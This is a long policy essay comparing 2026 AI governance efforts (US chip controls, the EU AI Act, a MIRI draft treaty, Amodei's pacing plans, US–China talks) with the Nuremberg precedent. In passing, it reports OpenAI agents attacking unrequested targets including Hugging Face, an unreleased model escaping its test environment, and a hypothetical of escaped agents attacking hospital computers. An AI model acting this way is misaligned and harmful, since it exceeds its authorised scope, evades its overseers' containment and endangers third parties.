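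A country can usually protect its leaders from a charge of aggression by staying out of the International Criminal Court, but a country that stayed out of the MIRI treaty would in practice face the same ban as its members, enforced by penalties instead of inspections.

In that respect the draft is like Nuremberg, where the Allies applied a rule to people whose government had no part in writing it. But the coalition's members would have stopped their own dangerous training first, whereas the Allies could not say they had first stopped their own wars. If the members denied a country chips, it could also regain access by joining the coalition on terms published in advance. The American export rules give China no such way to get off the list.

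### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Most proposals from inside the industry would keep the American lead that the MIRI draft gives up. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development and tried to combine restraint at home with the restrictions on China.

He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

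In 2023, Amodei thought the pause others were calling for made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking companies to stop training.

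His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else, and he asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
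- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that they comply.

Amodei's steps are for the democracies to slow down, secure their lead and approach China, though he wrote that they "do not need to be taken strictly in order". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described the last step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so talks and chip restrictions would happen at the same time.

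The outside evaluators and the limits on progress would bind Amodei's own side, starting with his own company. This is roughly the reverse of 1945, when the states that wrote the rule did not intend to let their court examine their own conduct. But the chip restrictions would stay one-sided even if China agreed to slow down.

The restrictions matter to the plan because slowing down uses up a lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that American developers are about six months ahead. If the Americans cut their pace by half while Chinese developers kept moving at the old American speed, the Chinese would catch up after a year. By then the Americans would have made six months' worth of progress instead of twelve, so the slowdown would have gained them six months for safety work. Cutting the pace by a quarter would let them stay ahead for two years, but the gain would still be six months, because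 the time gained before China catches up equals the original lead whatever the size of the cut.

Amodei wants a year or two. Without Chinese cooperation, the United States can get that only if its lead is longer or China moves more slowly. If a shortage of chips held Chinese developers to 80% of the old American speed, they would need 20 months to catch up with Americans working at half speed, which would give the Americans 10 extra months. Real progress isn't this regular, but the example shows why someone who sincerely wants to slow American AI might also want to keep chips from China. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

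Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and he asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage he takes Amodei to want. He also finds it contradictory to warn that AI may become powerful enough to escape human control, yet expect the United States to control it merely by getting there first.

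Amodei can answer the last point, because the plan uses the lead to gain time to make AI controllable. Bauschard's question about China is harder to answer. A shortage of chips might make a slowdown more attractive to Beijing, since its developers would give up less, and Washington could offer to relax the controls in return. But Amodei wants to keep the controls, so China would be agreeing to slow down while behind, and might reasonably conclude that the agreement would make the American lead permanent.

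*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei, speaking to the UN Security Council in September, suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to check that the others were keeping their promises and set up a global alert system. The weapons ban would bind the states that wrote it as much as any others, and nearly every state has already promised not to make biological weapons by any method.

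### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun talking about AI on equal terms, although they have promised each other very little. In the week of 21 September 2026, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump was less keen in public, posting on the morning of his summit with Xi that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Roytburg notes that loosening the chip controls was among Xi's main requests that week.

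The summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments soon confirmed the notification idea. The White House called it a "bilateral communication channel" (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). China described it as a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, to continue in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

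On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

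Nothing made public favours either country. But a channel for warnings is useful only if someone sends them, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escape from a test and start attacking hospital computers in Ohio. Chinese officials could use the channel to tell Washington quickly, but neither government has published a rule that would oblige it to warn the other or let the other country's experts examine the model.

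Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reported, and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Joe Biden and Xi had said more narrowly in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

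The promise about military decisions is the most interesting because the European texts leave out that subject. It would restrain the two governments' own armed forces, but it is extremely vague. A commander is "involved" in some sense whether he approves a list of two hundred targets in a minute or studies each target for an hour. Nikitchenko and Jackson argued for days over a few words in the Axis clause because a court was going to apply them. No court or inspector will apply the Shenzhen promise, so neither side had much reason to make it precise.

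### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have spent years trying to write a precise rule on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human action. For example, a drone might search an area and fire at whatever its software classifies as a tank. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Each of its protocols restricts particular weapons and binds only the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people.

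In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The Dutch chair drafted a text and kept revising it. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to begin negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The broader idea of a binding instrument had more support, with Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counting 98 states halfway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

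The conference nevertheless failed to start negotiations. It works by consensus, so one government can block the others. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and then refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain undecided. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

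The meeting ended on 21 November, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks is right, the American government accepted the principle of human involvement in military AI in the same week that, in Løvold's view, it helped to prevent states from making law on the subject. These positions are compatible, because a government may sincerely intend to keep humans in charge and still not want a treaty that lets others argue about whether it has. But a country that has only that government's promise to rely on can't do much if the government changes its mind.

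Supporters could take the subject to another forum and adopt a treaty without Russia or the United States. Other states did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Such a treaty would fully bind the states that wrote it, but it would leave out the armies most likely to use the weapons. Similarly, the countries that have joined the Kampala amendments are mostly ones that rarely invade others.

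### Where the 1945 pattern recurs

The comparison with 1945 remains an inference, but none of the texts above prohibits something for every state while allowing inspections only of a rival's laboratories, which would be the equivalent of the signed Nuremberg Charter. The American export controls are more one-sided than the Charter because they contain no general judgment about dangerous AI that a Chinese diplomat could quote against Washington, as Blakeney quoted the Pact at Tokyo.

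Among the rules that have taken effect, the more demanding ones mainly restrain the other side. The Allies could hang people under their Charter, but they excluded their own officials from it. The export controls carry real penalties and work against a rival's AI industry, while the incident channel and the Shenzhen promises apply equally to both governments and require almost nothing of them. The MIRI treaty, which nobody has signed, would place heavy demands on all its parties equally.

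The AI Act is the main exception. It puts enforceable duties on Europe's own companies, so governments are evidently willing to restrain their own side in commerce. They are much less willing when the rules would affect their armed forces or their position relative to a rival.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Where the limit stands | Are its authors bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | National law, in force | In the definition, through listed destinations and buyers | American chip sellers are; American AI developers are not |
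| EU AI Act | Regional law, in force | In an exemption for military, defence and national security uses | Their companies are; their armed forces are not |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since 2024 | In exemptions for defence and national security | Yes, outside those two fields |
| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | In penalties for non-members and in control of the council | Yes, including the United States and China |
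| Amodei's pacing plan | Proposal; Anthropic has adopted the first step | In the export controls it would keep | Yes on pace; no on access to chips |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | None made public | Equally, but with no published duty to send a warning |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Announced by Bessent in November 2026 | None made public | Equally, but only by a political promise |
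| Instrument on autonomous weapons | Under discussion, with no mandate to negotiate a binding ban | Not settled | Only if it becomes binding and they accept it |

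## How AI rules among developers treat rivals

A company that wants its competitors bound by a rule has to ask a government to impose it. Critics suspect that the leading AI companies are doing this when they call for safety rules. The usual term is regulatory capture, which means that an industry's firms steer its regulation to suit themselves, often by keeping newcomers out.

There are three ways a safety law could favour the companies that asked for it. It could set a threshold that covers their competitors but not themselves. It could impose the same duty on everyone when large companies can meet it more cheaply. Or it could single out developers by the country they come from.

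### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. This threshold is 100 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, and about 25 times what MIRI's researchers think it took to train DeepSeek-R1. These developers must publish basic information about each new model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt.

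The heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold, as amended. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that this law and the other two make developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and that Anthropic helped to pass all three.

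In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whatever their nationality. If the comparison with 1945 holds at all here, it is reversed, because the law puts the burden on the strongest parties and excuses weaker ones. The revenue threshold does leave a safety gap, since a start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no customers could train a dangerous model and escape most of the duties.

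### A fixed cost for a large and a small developer

A critic can reply that these duties hardly burden a big company. If, hypothetically, complying with a law cost every developer, large or small, $10 million a year for testers, security staff and lawyers, a big company could bear that more easily than a small one.

| Developer's revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Cost if the law exempts revenue up to $500 million |
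|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $100 million | 10% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the smallest developer pays 200 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest developer does. If small developers are exempt, the smallest pays nothing, and the company that has just outgrown the exemption pays the largest share of its revenue.

A threshold based on computing power also spares most small firms. At half its top speed, an H100 chip would need about 56 million hours to perform 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. At $2 an hour, the training run would cost roughly $112 million, and a developer that can afford that can probably find another $10 million. But the extra cost would still matter to a laboratory with rich backers and few customers, the kind of company that might overtake the leaders.

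Amodei wants to go beyond disclosure. In the same essay, he proposed that outside testers examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release. These tests would cost far more than publishing a document, so exempting small developers would save them more money but also be more dangerous.

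### American measures against Chinese models

The American rules that name Chinese developers are much closer to the Soviet draft of July 1945, although this comparison is an inference. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred civilian federal agencies from using anything made by DeepSeek. The order took effect immediately and also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. An American contractor that had built a document-search tool on a DeepSeek model would lose those agencies as customers for it, even if the tool ran entirely on American servers.

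Private companies can use Chinese models, and many do. Zhang cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models have handled over 30% of American companies' usage every week since February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the order may still influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose.

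The US government has hesitated to go further. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, which restricts American firms' exports to the organisations on it, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban on such models by mid-October, and no listings over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the government and American developers clamping down on methods that Chinese companies had long relied on.

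Members of Congress want more. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The report's strongest argument concerns a model from Zhipu, a Chinese company already on the Entity List. Zhipu released the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, so anyone can download it and strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The report cites an American developer's finding that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

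A competitor's claims about Zhipu's model may be biased, although a government standards institute also rated the model the most capable at cyberattacks of any open-weight model so far. The more serious problem is that the argument applies to any open model with the same abilities. A developer's nationality matters if its government can demand users' data or order it to plant a hidden flaw, but it doesn't determine whether a criminal can use the model to break into a hospital's computers.

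Amodei has made a similar point against his own apparent interest. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) quotes his July argument that banning American businesses from using these models would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with stricter enforcement of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The tests would bind Anthropic too, but the other two measures would mainly restrain its Chinese rivals.

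### The staff letter and OpenAI's pauses

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports 1,224 signatures. In an early tally, 546 were from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

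Some critics thought established companies were trying to keep newcomers from catching up. Others, the AI Daily Brief reported, asked why people who thought their work was moving too fast did not simply stop. These complaints are in tension, because if the signatories' companies had stopped alone, they would have lost ground to their rivals, which is the last thing a company trying to shut out competitors would want. But a slowdown that everyone joined might keep the signatories' employers at the top of the field.

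OpenAI has shown that a company can slow down without a law. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Later that month, he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would again.

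In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's earlier pause is only modest evidence that the company would keep such an agreement, because it had just lost control of a model and had its own reasons to stop.

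### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published the sequel to his September essay on the same day. He wants Congress to pass a law based on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, says would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
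- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Every company would have to admit the outside evaluators he had proposed in September.
- A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve later ones.
- Companies could not train or deploy models past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

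The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that then build even better ones. Amodei suggested an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

The charge of capture fits some of these principles better than others. Compulsory testing has a large fixed cost, so it probably helps rich companies against poorer ones that are close behind. The waiting period could do the opposite. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model three months before a competitor finishes one just as good. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, Anthropic must wait 90 days before using its model for research, by which time the competitor has caught up and may face no wait. If the rule covers both models, Anthropic keeps its lead. The effect therefore depends largely on how Congress would define a "significantly" more capable model.

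Two of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to shield itself would want the opposite of both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions and notes that Amodei also backs three bills meant to restrain China. Of his proposals, those bills are the most plainly aimed at a rival.

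### What Anthropic has done on its own

Amodei also listed steps Anthropic was taking without being legally required to. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident forced the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later ones more capable, though safety research can go ahead. It is also moving more than 100 staff, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work.

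No statute requires any of these steps, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. It would be easier for outsiders to catch Anthropic breaking some of them than others.

| Step | Who could check it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators know what access they have | Anthropic withdraws the access |
| Training delay until at least January | Someone with inside access | Anthropic decides it is ready |
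| Pause in general releases | Anyone, by watching for a new model | Anthropic decides its safeguards are good enough |
| 14-day wait before use in research | Someone with inside access | Anthropic ends the experiment |
| Staff moved to safety work | Employees and evaluators | Anthropic moves them back |

The evaluators matter most, because they could check the others. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture, and METR, which evaluates AI models. But Anthropic invited all three to take part.

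Anthropic could make some steps more binding by writing them into its published framework. California penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a 14-day wait written into it would become enforceable. The company could still change the framework later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### The critics and the argument from cost

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written in September before Amodei gave these details, Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic and that the company could revise any of them once it became inconvenient. He is particularly doubtful about the evaluators. If Anthropic's funders pay them well, he argues, they are not independent, and if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk, they will soon apply for jobs there.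 He adds that banks tolerate supervisors only because the government requires them.

That last point is a good argument for a law, and Amodei now wants one that would let licensed testers stop a training run. It is still a fair criticism of Anthropic's current evaluators.

Developers of open models have a different complaint. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, thinks the greater danger is that a few companies and countries will control AI. Roytburg observes that the safety regime Anthropic and OpenAI propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. In July, Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter defending open models. OpenAI signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

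Amodei's June proposal would let the authorities block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could obey by switching it off, but a developer that has published the weights can't recall the copies others have downloaded, so it could never fully comply. The rule would therefore fall mainly on developers that publish their weights, even though it names nobody. There is still a good reason for it, because nobody can repair a dangerous model once a criminal has a copy.

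Meta, which has released open models, is divided. Roytburg lists its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the American technology leaders who did not support Amodei and Altman, but Meta's chief scientist had signed the staff letter in July. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, also disagreed with Amodei's September plan. These critics have interests too, since a slowdown would probably reduce demand for chips.

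Anthropic's defenders can answer that it has made sacrifices for its principles. A cynical company would promise to be careful as readily as a sincere one, because the promise requires no sacrifice, but it would be more reluctant to accept a delay that risks losing customers. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

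It is less clear how much the delay cost Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. Investors may have thought that a safer model would sell better, or that a law was coming and Anthropic was ready for it. The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, but it weakens the claim that only a sincere company would have chosen it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that the company's June call for a slowdown came days after it reportedly filed to go public.

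Olle Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, thinks its 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI could escape human control after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that by 84 days, whereas the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 360 to 540. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors must too.

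Anthropic's reluctance is understandable if it believes a less careful company would take its place. But the argument from cost is weakest here, because Anthropic has accepted only the short wait on its own and left the expensive one to a law that would also bind its rivals. Even if Anthropic were completely sincere, as Jackson probably was in London, the law could still be unfair to those rivals.

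## Enforcing a one-sided rule when nobody has surrendered

An unfair rule can still work if the countries that wrote it can make others obey it. The Allies could do this in 1945 because Germany had surrendered unconditionally and they had imprisoned most of the accused and seized the German government's files. No country that writes AI rules for a rival has any of these advantages.

### What victory gave the Allies

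Germany's armed forces surrendered on 8 May 1945. On 5 June the four Allied powers announced that they had taken over supreme authority in Germany, including all the powers of its government. After that, no German authority could refuse to hand over a suspect or withdraw from the arrangement.

The victors of the First World War had lacked control over the people they wanted to try. In the Treaty of Versailles they promised to try Kaiser Wilhelm II for an offence against "the sanctity of treaties", but he had fled to the Netherlands, which refused to give him up. Germany had signed an armistice and kept its own government, which refused to hand over hundreds of other suspects.

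Custody still mattered in 1946. The Nuremberg judges sentenced Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, to death in his absence, but nobody could carry out the sentence because nobody could find him. (He had in fact died in Berlin in May 1945.)

The captured files let prosecutors prove plans that the accused would otherwise have denied. This was harder in Tokyo because Japanese officials had burned documents for much of the roughly two weeks between the announcement of the surrender and the arrival of the occupation forces. Prosecutors there had to rely more on witnesses and private diaries.

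A government has similar powers over AI companies on its own territory. It can seize their records, arrest their executives and close their data centres. But the engineers who might train a forbidden model in China live in Beijing and Hangzhou, and the records of the training run would be on Chinese servers. An American prosecutor can't reach either without the Chinese government's help, and a Chinese prosecutor would need the American government's help to reach engineers and records in California.

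Whoever writes a rule for a foreign rival can therefore only deny the rival something it needs, threaten to hurt it, or get its consent.

### Two states and two kinds of rule

A simple example from game theory shows why states consent more readily to a reciprocal rule. Arcadia and Ruritania both build advanced AI. In each period, such as a year, each state chooses to pace its development or race ahead. The invented scores below measure how good the result is for each state.

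| What the two states do | Arcadia gets | Ruritania gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Arcadia races, Ruritania paces | 5 | 0 |
| Arcadia paces, Ruritania races | 0 | 5 |

If they play only once, each does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

Suppose Arcadia announces that Ruritania must pace while Arcadia goes on racing. Ruritania gets 0 if it complies and 1 if it races, minus any penalty. It therefore complies only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is at least 1. If Arcadia catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 2. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must be at least 10, which is twice the largest prize in the table.

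Patience doesn't help, because if Ruritania complies, it will only get 0 again next year. Compensation could help. Arcadia gains 4 when Ruritania complies, so it could give Ruritania 1.5 a year for pacing and still keep 2.5. In practice, the compensation might be access to chips.

Under a reciprocal rule, both states pace, but if either is caught racing, both race from then on. A state that cheats gets 5 this year instead of 3, then 1 every later year instead of 3, so it gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later year. If it values each year half as much as the one before, the later losses add up to 2 and cancel the gain. Both states therefore comply if each values next year at least half as much as this one. The rule needs no court or outside penalty because the loss of future cooperation is enough to deter cheating.

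The states still need to notice a breach. If cheating stays hidden for two years, the cheating state gets the payoff of 5 twice, and each state must value next year at least about 71% as much as this one for the rule to hold. If it stays hidden for four years, the figure is 84%.

### What the example leaves out

Real rivals are rarely equal. If Arcadia is so far ahead that it would get 4 from an open race, it has no reason to accept 3. The chip controls may put the United States in this position, because they make an open race more attractive to it.

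The example also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. If there were a 10% chance each year of a false alarm that ends cooperation, the weight the states must place on next year would rise only from 50% to about 56%. But the agreement would end after ten years on average, even if nobody cheated. The states could agree to start again after a quarrel, but that would also weaken the penalty for cheating.

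The most serious omission is the possibility of a decisive lead. If racing alone for one year let a state dominate its rival permanently, it would get 5 every year and never face the collapse of cooperation, so no amount of patience would make it comply. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its first owner such a lead will therefore trust a promise much less than someone who expects a long competition, even if they agree about everything else.

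The table also counts racing alone as a gain, with a value of 5. If an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, that gain could be illusory, and a state that understood this would pace without any rule. But the two governments would have to believe in the danger, and so far they have not acted as if they did.

### How far the chip controls hold China back

The American chip controls work by denial rather than penalty, so they make racing slower and more expensive for China whether or not anyone catches a particular company doing it. The evidence suggests that they have restricted China's supply of computing power much more than they have held back its models.

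In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. Combining this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they concluded that the chips running there were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

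SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still well below Colossus 2 today. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

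The gap in chip production is even wider than the gap between the two buildings. Production figures also include chips that a country might spread over many smaller sites, which a comparison of two buildings could miss. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, and that Huawei's will supply less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's because they are also weaker. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) traces much of this gap to the export controls, which keep Huawei from getting the best chip-making machines.

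The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as all its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028.

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, they have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

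These estimates use different tests and depend on the date. A Chinese developer looks closest just after it releases a model. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K3, by the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September. In the same report, the researcher Samm Sacks calls the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile".

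The gap is small partly because Chinese companies have not had to rely on Chinese chips. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports the White House's claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken improperly from American models. McGuire thinks China is staying six to eight months behind by "becoming more reliant on U.S. technology, not less". If he is right, the size of the gap depends partly on how well Chinese companies evade the controls.

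The Commerce Department has tried to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) describes a rule due for publication on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. The rule will require a licence to supply American chips to any overseas data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s.

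The rule may already be having an effect. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models but expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had hoped to release its next model in November and may now have to wait until 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and Chinese companies might have reasons to exaggerate or hide the damage.

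Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That would be a fairly modest result for four years of controls, since the lag has been longer in the past.

### Do the controls buy time or speed up substitution?

Supporters of the controls need to show only that China would be closer to catching up without them, not that the controls stop it. The Council on Foreign Relations has estimated that US exports of three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is a strong argument, because a sale of that size would undo years of scarcity at once.

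The same article contains a weaker claim, that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of what Nvidia is making this year. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2027, but probably not eight times as much. Huawei is far behind on either estimate.

Opponents reply that the controls have given Chinese companies a reason to build a complete replacement for American technology. DeepSeek is their best example. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). According to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), the company said these chips were already handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

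Free software of this kind could matter more than the chips DeepSeek buys. Nvidia is strong partly because AI programmers know its tools and have written most of their code for them. When a leading laboratory rewrites such code for Huawei's chips and gives it away, every other Chinese company can switch more cheaply.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade between the two companies. Huawei has chips but no leading laboratory to demonstrate what they can do, and DeepSeek has leading models but can't buy the computing power it needs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. Without export controls, DeepSeek would probably have had much less reason to work with Huawei.

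But DeepSeek's announcement concerned only running a finished model, which is easier than training a new one. SemiAnalysis, which also published Shan and Patel's piece, had earlier reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Better software also can't produce the missing memory. And the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls aren't the only cause of substitution.

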